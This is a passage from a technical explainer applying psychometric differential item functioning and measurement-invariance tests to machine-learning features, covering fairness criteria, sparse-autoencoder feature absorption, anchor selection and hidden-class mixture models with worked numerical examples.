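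DIF in a machine-scored test can also come from the question itself. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied an English speaking test scored by human raters and by BERT, a language model. Among students of similar proficiency, they found a moderate amount of DIF by native language in grades 9 to 12. *Introduction to aiDIF*, the guide to a software package, describes how to separate the sources by running the same DIF analysis on human and AI scores, then testing whether the difference between groups changes from one to the other.

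### Differential algorithmic functioning

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, apply the tests to decisions. They match people on a *fair attribute*, meaning one or more variables that can justify the decision. An algorithm is free of *differential algorithmic functioning* (DAF) if

Pr(decision | fair attribute, group) = Pr(decision | fair attribute)

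This is the definition of measurement invariance with a decision in place of a response. Like DIF, DAF can be uniform or nonuniform.

Suk and Han note that the true label can replace the fair attribute. The condition then requires the same detection rate and false-alarm rate in every group, which machine-learning researchers already call *separation* or *equalized odds*. So for a yes-or-no label, psychometrics adds significance tests, measures of a difference's size, and the distinction between uniform and nonuniform differences, but not a new standard of fairness.

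Besides Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression, Suk and Han use a residual-based test. The analyst predicts the decision from the fair attribute alone, using a combination of machine-learning methods, and subtracts the prediction from the actual decision. For example, a pupil with a 20% predicted chance of repeating a year has a residual of 0.8 if the algorithm holds the pupil back and −0.2 if it doesn't. A difference between the groups' average residuals suggests uniform DAF, and a difference between their average squared residuals suggests nonuniform DAF. The test doesn't assume the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, but its check for nonuniform DAF gave false alarms in 9% to 10% of simulations with purely uniform DAF, about twice the intended 5%.

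Suk and Han's real example is about which American kindergarten pupils should repeat the year. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 60 facts about each of 11,532 pupils to predict whether the school had held the pupil back. The fair attribute was a single ability score that combined six tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge. They turned the forest's predictions into decisions at six thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50, and tested each set of decisions for DAF by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty.

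The overall rate of repeating differed between groups at every threshold, for all four groupings. After matching on ability, differences by gender, race and ethnicity remained at thresholds up to 0.40, and both logistic regression and the residual test classified them as nonuniform. For poverty, logistic regression detected no DAF at any threshold, but the residual test detected nonuniform DAF at thresholds below 0.40. Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can make the algorithm free of DAF.

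The tests don't justify that conclusion. Few pupils repeat kindergarten, and a higher threshold selects even fewer, so DAF may have disappeared or the tests may have had too little data to detect it. Even at 0.45, the fitted curves for race and poverty separated somewhat among the pupils with the lowest ability scores. An estimate of the remaining difference, with an interval around it, would be better evidence than a p-value above 0.05.

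### A feature that misses most of a rare group

Suppose that a feature either fires, which indicates a positive label, or stays silent. The test data contain 1,000 common and 20 rare inputs with each label:

| True label | Common inputs, fires / silent | Rare inputs, fires / silent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 950 / 50 | 4 / 16 | 76 |
| Negative | 50 / 950 | 1 / 19 | 1 |

The feature is right on 1,923 of the 2,040 inputs, or 94.3%. It is right on 95% of the common inputs but 57.5% of the rare ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

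For the Mantel-Haenszel test, the common inputs are the reference group, the rare inputs are the focal group, and firing counts as a right answer. Both rows contain 1,020 inputs, so the total cancels out of the formula:

α = (950 × 16 + 50 × 19) / (50 × 4 + 950 × 1) = 16,150 / 1,150 = 14.0

The test statistic is 95, far above the cut-off of 3.84. The ETS delta is −6.2, with a 95% interval from about −9.2 to −3.2, which puts the feature in class C. Once someone has labelled the group, 40 rare inputs are enough to detect a fault of this size.

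However, the odds ratio of 14 describes the fault poorly. The feature detects 95% of common positives and 20% of rare ones, but its false-alarm rate is 5% in both groups. The pooled figure therefore combines an odds ratio of 76 for positives with one of 1 for negatives. It also depends heavily on the single rare negative on which the feature fired. If the feature had not fired there, α would have been 81. Adding the label-by-group term to the logistic regression gives a statistic of 6.3, which shows that the gap depends on the label and the DIF is therefore nonuniform.

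### A feature that reverses in a rare group

The word "wonderful" usually indicates a favourable review, but in a sarcastic review it may indicate the opposite. A feature of this kind could produce the following counts:

| True label | Common inputs, fires / silent | Rare inputs, fires / silent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 950 / 50 | 1 / 19 | 361 |
| Negative | 50 / 950 | 19 / 1 | 1/361 |

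Overall accuracy is still 93.2%, although the feature is right on only 2 of the 40 rare inputs. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

α = (950 × 19 + 50 × 1) / (50 × 1 + 950 × 19) = 1

The standard test therefore finds no difference between the groups. If the groups behaved alike, the feature would fire on about 932 common positives and 68 common negatives, 1,000 in total. It actually fires on 950 and 50, which also total 1,000. The shortfall among rare positives exactly offsets the excess among rare negatives.

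Logistic regression without the label-by-group term fails in the same way, with a group coefficient of exactly zero. When the term is included, its coefficient β₃ is −11.8 and the test statistic is about 200.

In Suk and Han's simulations, which had 1,000 people in each group, the same thing happened with milder differences. When the advantage switched from one group to the other across the fair attribute and balanced out, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 4.8% of the data sets, no more than chance would produce, while the interaction term flagged 88%. For uniform differences, Mantel-Haenszel and the group term in logistic regression each detected about 97%.

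Exact cancellation happens only by coincidence. If there were only ten rare negatives and the feature fired on nine of them, α would be about 2.1. Mantel-Haenszel would then flag the feature, but an α of 2.1 would badly understate the problem, because the feature would be wrong on 28 of 30 rare inputs.

With a yes-or-no label, a simpler safeguard is to compare the groups' detection rates and false-alarm rates separately. In this example, the detection rates are 95% and 5% and the false-alarm rates are 5% and 95%, so the problem is obvious. The interaction term is more useful when the matching variable has many levels, such as the severity of a disease, because each level may contain too few rare inputs to examine separately.

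### Features inside language models

The tests so far need a feature that someone can name. A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in terms of features that are easier to interpret, called *latents*. It has two steps:

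f = σ(W₁ × a + b₁)

â = W₂ × f + b₂

The encoder, the first line, turns the activations a into a much longer list of latents f, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, the second line, adds up a fixed direction for each active latent to produce â, a reconstruction of the original activations. As Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, explain, the standard version learns by minimising

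‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most latents silent. Researchers then name a latent by looking at the tokens on which it is most active. A latent that responds to "sun", "seven" and "sister" might get the name "starts with S".

A feature's name can be wrong in a way that its most active examples don't show. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one of them, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But the latent did not activate on "short", a word that the model could spell.

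A different latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that information. To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. It fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent represents part of what a general latent otherwise would, and the general latent doesn't fire on those inputs.

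Here the model can answer correctly even though the latent fails. The chest X-ray models that Kale and Bajwa tested had the opposite problem. They gave the wrong answer even though they had the right information internally.

The penalty on active latents causes absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. An autoencoder with one latent per direction would represent "short" with two latents of value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead had a direction halfway between the two, it could reconstruct the activations just as well on its own with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. This works because every "short" starts with S, so the "short" direction never appears without the "starts with S" direction.

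Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

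### Measuring absorption

To detect absorption, one must first know that the information is present in the model. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read that letter from the model's activations. Their procedure then has four steps:

1. Find the latent or latents that represent the letter. Sometimes two share the work legitimately, such as one for "L" and one for "l", so the procedure adds another latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
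2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall without each active latent.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

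The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They consider the rate an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent fires weakly. The procedure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then the model has moved information about the letter to a later position in the text.

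They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones and some that they trained on two other language models. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once. Changing these settings didn't eliminate it. No autoencoder's latents matched the probe at identifying first letters.

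Karvonen and colleagues later extended the measure to partial absorption, to several absorbing latents and to all layers. They compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. As the number of latents rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together at several levels of detail. That design also had the best absorption scores, although its reconstructions were somewhat less accurate than those of some other designs. Automated ratings of the latents' interpretability generally improved over the same range, so a researcher who relied on those ratings alone could choose a larger autoencoder and get more of these hidden gaps.

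Researchers have since used absorption to check the effects of other changes to a model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) tests whether existing sparse autoencoders still work after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it needs less compute to run. The paper includes absorption among its measures because averages can hide broken latents. An overall reconstruction score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of latents behave wrongly. Removing the smallest weights did more damage than pruning with methods that also use the activations, and the middle layers were the most sensitive.

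### Absorption as a DIF test

Absorption fits the DIF framework if tokens define the groups. The item is latent 6510, the matching variable is whether a word starts with S, the reference group is all other words, and the focal group is occurrences of "short". If the latent fires on 950 of 1,000 other S-words and on none of 20 occurrences of "short", the Mantel-Haenszel statistic is 262, and the test flags the latent. The odds ratio is infinite because its formula divides by zero, so the difference in detection rates, 95 percentage points, describes the fault better.

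This test differs from an ordinary DIF test in three ways. First, "short" always starts with S, so the focal group has no negatives. The analyst can compare detection rates but not false-alarm rates, and can't tell uniform from nonuniform DIF. Second, twenty occurrences of the same word are much less independent than twenty people, since the latent is likely to respond to all of them in nearly the same way, so the statistic of 262 exaggerates the evidence. Third, someone has to suspect "short" in advance. Chanin and colleagues' procedure doesn't require this, because it starts with the words that the latent misses.

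Their procedure also gives more information about the cause. A DIF test would flag a latent that doesn't fire for any reason, including that the model lacks information about the word's spelling. The probe rules out that explanation, and the intervention in the third step identifies the latent that fires instead. Such interventions can also test whether a model relies on a suspect feature. A DIF test has an advantage when a latent fires only weakly on some words. The original absorption measure doesn't count these cases, but comparing average activation among words with the same first letter, as in differential feature functioning, could detect them.

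### Whether the tests apply to neural networks at all

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) sets aside measurement invariance methods on the grounds that they focus on statistical models such as factor analysis and cannot be applied directly to neural networks.

The objection has some force against full multiple-group factor analysis. That method infers an unseen construct from several items, and usually assumes that the items are related only because they all reflect that construct. A network's features come from shared calculations, so they can be related for many other reasons.

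When the analyst already has the true label, though, there is no unseen construct to infer. The equation from factor analysis becomes an ordinary regression that anyone can fit separately in each group:

feature = τ + λ × label + error

Here λ is the loading, not the autoencoder's penalty. Firing and positive labels count as 1, and silence and negative labels count as 0. For the feature that misses most rare positives, the intercept τ is 0.05 in both groups, but the loading λ falls from 0.90 among common inputs to 0.15 among rare ones. For the feature that reverses on rare inputs, τ rises from 0.05 to 0.95 and λ changes from 0.90 to −0.90. Both features fail metric invariance. The calculation is the same whether the feature is a column in a table or a latent in a language model.

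Quiroga and colleagues propose measuring how much each activation changes when the input is transformed, for example by rotating an image. They call a network f invariant to a transformation t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. This compares an input with an altered copy of itself, whereas measurement invariance compares different inputs that share the same level of a construct. A network can be invariant in the first sense but not the second. For example, a pneumothorax detector could give identical scores to an X-ray and its rotated copy and still miss half of the pneumothorax patients who have no drain. The method needs no labels, but it requires a transformation, and no simple transformation turns "short" into another word that starts with S.

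The objection becomes more serious when the analyst has no label to trust and must estimate the construct from the model's own features.

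## Choosing what to match inputs on

A DIF test compares groups after matching their inputs on some variable, and the result depends on which variable is used. A trusted true label is the obvious choice. Without one, the analyst has to use something the model produces, either its final score or the sum of its features other than the one being tested. These choices test different properties, and a feature can have one without the others.

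| What the analyst matches on | What the analyst then compares between groups | Related fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| True label | How often the feature fires | Separation |
| The model's own score | How often the label is positive | Sufficiency |
| A scale built from other features | How often the feature fires | Conditional parity |

Separation compares groups' detection and false-alarm rates, so it matches inputs on their true label. Sufficiency matches inputs on their score instead, and those with the same score should have the same chance of a positive label, whichever group they belong to. Suk and Han test conditional parity when their fair attribute is something other than the true label. A scale built from the other features can replace that attribute.

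Psychometricians were already debating some of these criteria in the early 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell show that Cole's 1973 definition of fairness requires equal selection rates among people who would succeed, which is the half of separation that concerns positives. Linn's definition, from the same year, requires equal success rates among the people selected, which is half of sufficiency.

### Measurement invariance without prediction invariance

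Suppose a feature fires on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives in each of two groups of 1,000 inputs. In the first group, 500 inputs are positive. The feature fires on 450 positives and 50 negatives, so it is right 90% of the time when it fires. In the second group, 50 inputs are positive. The feature fires on 45 positives and 95 negatives, so it is right 32% of the time when it fires.

This feature has measurement invariance, because it treats inputs with the same label alike. It lacks *prediction invariance*, the property that a given feature value implies the same chance of the label in every group. Bayes' theorem explains the difference:

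odds of a positive label after firing = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets is 9 in both groups. The odds before firing are 1 in one group and 1/19 in the other, so the odds after firing are 9 and 9/19. When the ratio is the same in both groups, the odds after firing are equal only if the odds before firing were equal or the feature never fires on a negative.

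If a designer adjusted the feature so that firing meant the same thing in every group, a DIF test matched on the true label would flag it. To be right 90% of the time when it fires in the second group, while still detecting 90% of positives, the feature would have to fire on only 0.5% of negatives there, compared with 10% in the first group. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that researchers studying tests and researchers studying models both arrived at impossibility results of this kind. Except under special conditions, at most one of separation, sufficiency and *independence* (equal rates of positive decisions in every group) can hold.

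Ordinary training tends to favour sufficiency. According to the survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), it can emerge as a by-product when developers train a model purely for accuracy, because the two aims don't conflict in principle. A comparison matched on the model's own score may therefore find little, even when detection rates are far apart. The pressure towards sufficiency is weak for a rare group, though, since wrong scores on 0.5% of the data add little to the training loss. (Multicalibration, a stricter requirement, demands that scores keep their meaning in many overlapping groups at once.)

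### Millsap's result and the replies

In the 1990s the psychometrician Roger Millsap proved that a similar conflict exists for tests with continuous scores. If one factor explains the scores and the groups differ in that factor, a test can have measurement invariance, prediction invariance, or neither, but it cannot have both except in some special cases.

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derives a formula that helps to explain the conflict. Take one person from each group with the same score on a test that has measurement invariance. Scores contain error, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies somewhere between the score and the average of that person's group. When the scores are equally reliable in both groups, the two people's expected abilities differ by

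(1 − ω) × (difference between the groups' average abilities)

where ω is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that ability explains. If the focal group's average is one standard deviation lower and ω is 0.8, the focal-group member has an expected ability 0.2 standard deviations below that of the reference-group member with the same score. With ω at 0.95, the difference is 0.05.

The conflict therefore matters less as measurement improves. Sočan illustrates this with a ten-item resilience questionnaire. People with more education averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher, and the reliabilities were 0.79 and 0.84. For people who score at the less educated group's average, his formula gives a difference in expected resilience between the groups of only about 0.07 standard deviations. A single noisy feature is much less reliable than a questionnaire, so the difference could be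 much larger when matching on one.

In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) argue that psychologists who have to choose between measurement invariance and prediction invariance should choose measurement invariance. Insisting on prediction invariance can favor a biased test, since one way to achieve it is to add items that are harder for the lower-scoring group at equal ability. Prediction invariance also depends on which outcome the analyst predicts and when it is measured.

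They add that comparing predictions can make a test look biased against either group, depending on what is held equal. Suppose that two groups differ by one standard deviation in both test scores and job performance, and that the two measures correlate at 0.5 within each group. Among people with the same test score, the lower group performs 0.5 standard deviations worse on the job, which suggests that the test favours it. Among people with the same job performance, the lower group scores 0.5 standard deviations worse on the test, which suggests the opposite. Borsboom and colleagues resolve this conflict with a model that specifies what causes what. Ability produces test scores, so they compare people of equal ability.

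A different reply is to examine both properties together, as Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) did in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*. They used data on the SAT, the American university admission test, from students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. For the mathematics section, they rejected measurement invariance in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and White students and in 29.9% of those between Hispanic and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same value of the underlying factor. Earlier research had found that such tests predict higher college grades for ethnic minority students than those students go on to get, which looks like a bias in their favour. Culpepper and colleagues found that measurement differences may partly explain these differences in prediction. Nearly a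 quarter of the significant differences in the prediction lines' intercepts were also no longer significant once the analysis allowed for measurement error.

What to match inputs on depends on how the model's feature will be used. Someone checking whether a detector works as well on a rare group needs measurement invariance. A doctor interpreting a patient's alarm needs to know how often alarms are right in that patient's group. But this rate can differ between groups just because their base rates differ, so a difference doesn't show that the feature is faulty.

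### Invariant causal prediction

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned prediction invariance into a search procedure in 2016. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, starts from data that come in known groups, such as hospitals, and a list of candidate features:

1. Take every possible subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the label depends on those features in the same way in every group. In the linear version, this means the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
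3. Keep the subsets that pass, and report only the features that appear in all of them.

Suppose the label is whether a patient has had a heart attack, and the two candidate features are whether the patient smokes, which can cause a heart attack, and whether they have an aspirin prescription, which often follows one. Two hospitals have different shares of smokers and different prescribing habits. The empty subset fails because heart attacks are more common where more people smoke. Both subsets with aspirin fail because a prescription is stronger evidence of a heart attack in one hospital than in the other. Smoking alone passes, so the method reports smoking.

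The method is guaranteed, with a chosen probability such as 95%, to report only direct causes of the label. This assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the features and the label, and that the label comes about in the same way in every group, though the groups differ in other ways.

Features in an image are usually effects of the label. For example, a collapsed lung causes the faint line on the X-ray. A reliable detector of that line can behave like the feature with the 90% and 10% rates, and invariant causal prediction would reject it when the disease is more common in one group than in another. Invariant causal prediction suits features that come before the label, such as smoking or blood pressure. For features that result from the label, DIF tests matched on the label are more suitable.

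Rare groups cause a further problem because the tests in step 2 seldom reject any subset when one group has few inputs. If the empty subset passes, no feature can appear in every passing subset, so the method reports nothing. That is safe, but it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a sound feature.

### True labels that are too coarse or wrong

Matching on a true label avoids the problem of base rates but can still mislead if cases with the same label differ in severity between groups. Suppose a detector fires on 60% of mild cases and 95% of severe ones in both groups. If 20% of the common group's cases are mild, the detector finds 88% of them overall. If 80% of the rare group's cases are mild, it finds 67%. A test matched on "disease present" would flag this detector even though it is equally accurate in both groups on cases of the same severity.

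Borsboom and colleagues proved that this happens in general when a continuous quantity lies behind a yes-or-no label. They assumed that the test has measurement invariance and that the groups differ in average but not in spread. The group with the higher average then has a higher detection rate, and its positive decisions are correct more often. The group with the lower average has a lower false alarm rate, and its negative decisions are correct more often. Separate pass marks could remove some of these differences, but they would treat equally able people differently.

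In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected some errors in that work and showed that the conflict doesn't depend on its having assumed bell-shaped distributions. Their result holds for a broad family of distributions and for any procedure in which the chance of a positive decision rises with the underlying quantity. They also point out that the better-known impossibility results in machine learning, published in 2017, hold the error rates fixed and vary only the base rates. In the psychometric result, the error rates usually differ between groups.

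The remedy is to match on severity, if anyone has recorded it, as Li and colleagues did in part by comparing only small pneumothoraces.

Labels can also be wrong more often in one group than in another. Suppose a rare group contains 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones, and the labellers found only 50 of the ill. A sound feature fires on 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones in both the rare and the common group. According to the labels, it gives 90 false alarms among the rare group's 950 "healthy" patients, or 9.5%, but half of these are real cases that the labellers missed. If the labels are accurate in the common group, the false-alarm rate there is 5%, so a DIF test with enough data would flag the feature even though it is sound.

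A feature that relies on the same clue as the labellers might fire on 90% of the ill patients they found and on 5% of everyone else. These measured rates are the same as in the common group, but the feature detects just under half of the patients who are really ill. Matching on the label hides this fault, and more data labelled the same way would not reveal it.

### Anchors, purification and circularity

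An analyst without a usable label has to build the matching variable from the features, as test developers build it from items. Some items must then serve as anchors, which have to work equally in all groups. Wallin and Huang point out that a total score serves as an anchor even when nobody has chosen any. Leaving the item under study out of the total keeps it from distorting its own test, but any other faulty items remain in it.

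They give an example with five equally discriminating items. Measured in log-odds at equal ability, the differences between the groups are

0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8

so the first three items are sound. Suppose that the analyst mistakenly uses the last item as the only anchor. The differences become

−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0

and the focal group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. The three sound items now look faulty, and the worst one looks sound by construction. Both accounts predict exactly the same answers from every group, so no amount of response data can show which is right.

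Purification only partly avoids this problem, because it compares each item with the others, including any faulty ones. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) warn of *masking*, in which faulty items hide one another, and *swamping*, in which they make sound items look faulty.

A shared shortcut can cause both. Suppose a model has two reliable features and three that respond to the same shortcut. Half the inputs in each group are positive. Among common inputs, every feature fires on 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and the features make their errors independently. In a rare group the shortcut is absent, so the three features that respond to it fire on 20% of inputs whatever the label, while the reliable features work as before.

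The table gives the Mantel-Haenszel result on the ETS delta scale for a large data set in which the rare group makes up a tiny share of the inputs. A negative value means the feature fires less often on inputs from the rare group than on matched common inputs.

| Matching variable | Each sound feature | Each shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | −3.3 |
| Number of all five features that fire | +2.5 | −1.8 |
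| Number of the three shortcut features that fire | +2.0 | 0 |

When the analyst matches on all five features, the sound features look worse than the shortcuts. Among common inputs on which exactly two features fire, each of the five is equally likely to be one of the two, so each fires 40% of the time. Among rare-group inputs on which exactly two fire, each sound feature fires 71% of the time and each shortcut feature 19%, so the sound features appear to fire too readily.

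If purification drops the worst feature in each round, it removes the two sound features, one after the other. It then stops, because the three shortcut features fail together and show no DIF relative to one another, so the purified scale contains only shortcuts. Wallin and Huang make the general point that a procedure can settle on a stable set of anchors that are not invariant.

Matching on the total score can mislead even when every item is sound. If all the items discriminate equally well, as in the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information the answers give about ability. Otherwise, groups with different average ability can answer an item differently at the same total score, even though every item is invariant. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that studies relying strictly on observed measures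 cannot, in general, establish whether measurement bias is present.

### What methods without preset anchors assume

Several newer methods rely on an assumption about the overall pattern of DIF, so the analyst doesn't have to name anchors in advance.

Chen and colleagues assume that the true account has the smallest total absolute DIF of all the accounts that fit the data equally well. If all items discriminate equally, the method in effect treats the median item as free of DIF. The assumption holds whenever more than half of the items are free of DIF. In Wallin and Huang's example, the median difference is 0, so the method recovers the right account. The method also gives valid confidence intervals and p-values, which purification does not guarantee.

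If three of five features share a shortcut that lowers their log-odds in the rare group by 1.5, the true differences are 0, 0, −1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, with a median of −1.5. The method would classify the three shortcut features as sound and assign a difference of +1.5 to each of the two good ones.

Another approach requires the differences to add up to zero, while *approximate invariance* treats them all as small and scattered around zero. Comparing items in pairs can show that two items behave differently relative to each other, but not which one has DIF. Wallin and Huang list DIF that is widespread, or mostly in one direction, as an unsolved problem for methods without preset anchors.

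Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to educational testing, where experts review the questions and expect to revise or remove only a few. Nobody reviews a network's features this way, and training may cause many of them to rely on the same convenient clue, which would produce DIF in one direction. It is safer to get some evidence from outside the model, so that the features aren't checked only against one another. For example, experts could relabel a modest number of inputs from each group without seeing the suspected clue. This requires someone to have a group in mind.

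### When a flag means that several constructs were mixed

Matching can also fail because the matching score combines several constructs, even when no item is flawed. For example, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful material from language models. The audit treated 81 models as the test-takers and 398 prompts as the items. A model passed an item only if two other language models, acting as judges, both gave its response a perfect safety score.

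They sorted the models into three bands by their estimated overall tendency to refuse, then compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. To set the cut-off for flagging an item, they simulated 5,000 data sets without DIF and chose a value that the most extreme item exceeded in only 5% of them. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 13 items, and a version of logistic regression flagged 17.

HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 that come with a longer context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues estimated a separate refusal score for each kind of request and matched on that, the flags fell from 13 to 1 under Mantel-Haenszel and from 17 to 2 under logistic regression. Using a separate score for each of seven subjects of harm had a similar effect, though a few prompts about cybercrime still stood out.

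Other evidence also suggests that the single score mixes different things. A statistical model with three scores predicted held-out responses better than the best model with one. Scores for direct requests correlated at 0.79 with scores for requests in context, but at only 0.45 with scores for copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, and has little to do with declining a dangerous request. Two models could therefore have reached the same total in different ways, and that alone would make them differ on individual items.

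The drop in flags does not prove this explanation. The separate scores come from the same items that the analysis tests, so matching on them can hide a real difference between developers on one kind of request. For example, if one company had trained its models to be stricter about copyright, matching on the copyright score would remove most of that difference. The groups are also small, and models from one developer provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would, because they share training methods.

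The audit also compared closed models with open ones and flagged no items under any of the scores, although the closed models passed 78% of the items on average and the open ones 51%.

School tests show the same mixing on a much larger scale. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict each item's DIF between eight pairs of groups from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics items for American pupils in grades 3 to 11. They then used an attribution method to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. The text explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and White pupils, a comparison with fewer items and far fewer pupils per item.

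Many of the influential words, such as "summarize" and "equation", belonged to the subjects the tests were meant to cover. Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing items. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score, while boys do better on the remaining items. Only the writing items are flagged, because they are the minority and the total score mostly reflects the other items. The geometry questions in Zieky's example are flagged for the same reason.

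Some influential words had no such innocent explanation. Names such as "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour White pupils, and others, such as "a" and "two", looked like noise. The attributions are also only correlations. If one group is better at reading stories, the phrase "read the following story" may predict DIF, but deleting it would not change the DIF.

A flag on a model's feature may likewise come from the matching variable rather than from a fault in the feature. If a label such as "good essay" or "safe response" covers several abilities, the analyst can match inputs on each ability separately and check whether the flag remains. The separate scores should come from human ratings or from items outside the test, because scores built from the suspect features could hide a real fault while accounting for the mix of abilities.

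## Psychometric methods for groups nobody has named

The tests described so far compare groups that someone has already defined. A developer who doesn't suspect chest drains has no reason to label which X-rays show one, and so has no groups to compare. Test developers have the same problem when, for example, some students have seen leaked exam questions, since nobody has a list of those students. Mixture models and person-fit statistics are ways to look for such people using only their answers. Tree methods also use recorded facts about people, such as age, and search for the values at which the items start to behave differently.

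### Hidden classes

A mixture model assumes that the test-takers come from two or more unrecorded groups, called *latent classes*. It estimates the size of each class and which items work differently in it. This is possible because class membership affects which items people get wrong together.

Suppose two features are each right on 97% of common inputs but only 20% of inputs in a rare group that makes up 0.5% of the data. Their errors are independent within each of the two groups. Each feature is then wrong on 3.4% of all inputs. If there were no hidden group, two independent features with that error rate would both be wrong on about 11 inputs in 10,000. Here they are both wrong on about 41, of which 32 belong to the rare group. One feature's error rate isn't enough to detect the group, because a feature could also be wrong on 3.4% of inputs when there is no hidden group.

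Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, model the chance P that a person in class k answers item j correctly as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = aⱼ × θ + dⱼ + δⱼₖ

where θ is ability, aⱼ is the item's discrimination and dⱼ is its easiness. The term δⱼₖ is the item's DIF, the difference in log-odds between class k and the reference class at equal ability. It is zero for the reference class. Ability has a normal distribution in each class, with its own mean and spread. Since nobody knows a person's class, the likelihood of that person's answers is an average over the classes, weighted by their sizes.

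The method also has to work without anchors, so it needs another way to put the classes on one scale. Wallin and colleagues choose the parameters that minimise

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ|δⱼₖ|

The second part is an *L1 penalty*, which grows with the total absolute DIF. It sets many of the δ values to exactly zero, and the items with nonzero values count as faulty. A larger λ leaves fewer faulty items. To choose λ, the method refits the model without the penalty for each of a range of values, keeping the zeros fixed, and selects the version with the best balance between fit and number of parameters.

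The penalty sets the right scale only if few items are faulty. If every item is harder for a hidden class by an amount proportional to the item's discrimination, the fitted model attributes the difference to lower ability and shows no DIF. Similarly, if all of a model's features weakened together on some group of inputs, the group would seem to have less of the construct. An analyst with a trusted label could avoid this by using the label in place of θ.

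In simulations with two classes, Wallin and colleagues used tests of 25 or 50 items, and 40% of the items had DIF of 0.5 to 1.5 in log-odds. The hidden class contained 10%, 20% or 50% of the respondents. The results tables list samples of 1,000 and 5,000 people, but the description of the design gives 500 and 1,000. The method found about 95% of the items with DIF in the shorter test and over 99% in the longer one, and it flagged none of the other items.

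The method was much less successful at identifying which people belonged to the hidden class. With 1,000 respondents, 25 items and a hidden class of 10%, it put 7.8% of people in the wrong class, compared with 10% if everyone had been assigned to the reference class. Even with the true parameter values, the error would have been 7.7%, so the limit is the amount of information in one person's 25 answers. The method was also told the correct number of classes in the simulations, and none of them tested a hidden class nearly as small as 0.5%.

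Wallin and colleagues then analysed a university mathematics test with 3,000 examinees and 26 questions. The model with two classes fitted best, and it put 26% of the examinees in the second class. The last seven questions showed DIF and were all harder for that class, probably because its members ran out of time. On one of these questions, the estimates imply that 79% of reference-class examinees with an ability of zero would answer correctly, compared with 38% of equally able examinees in the second class.

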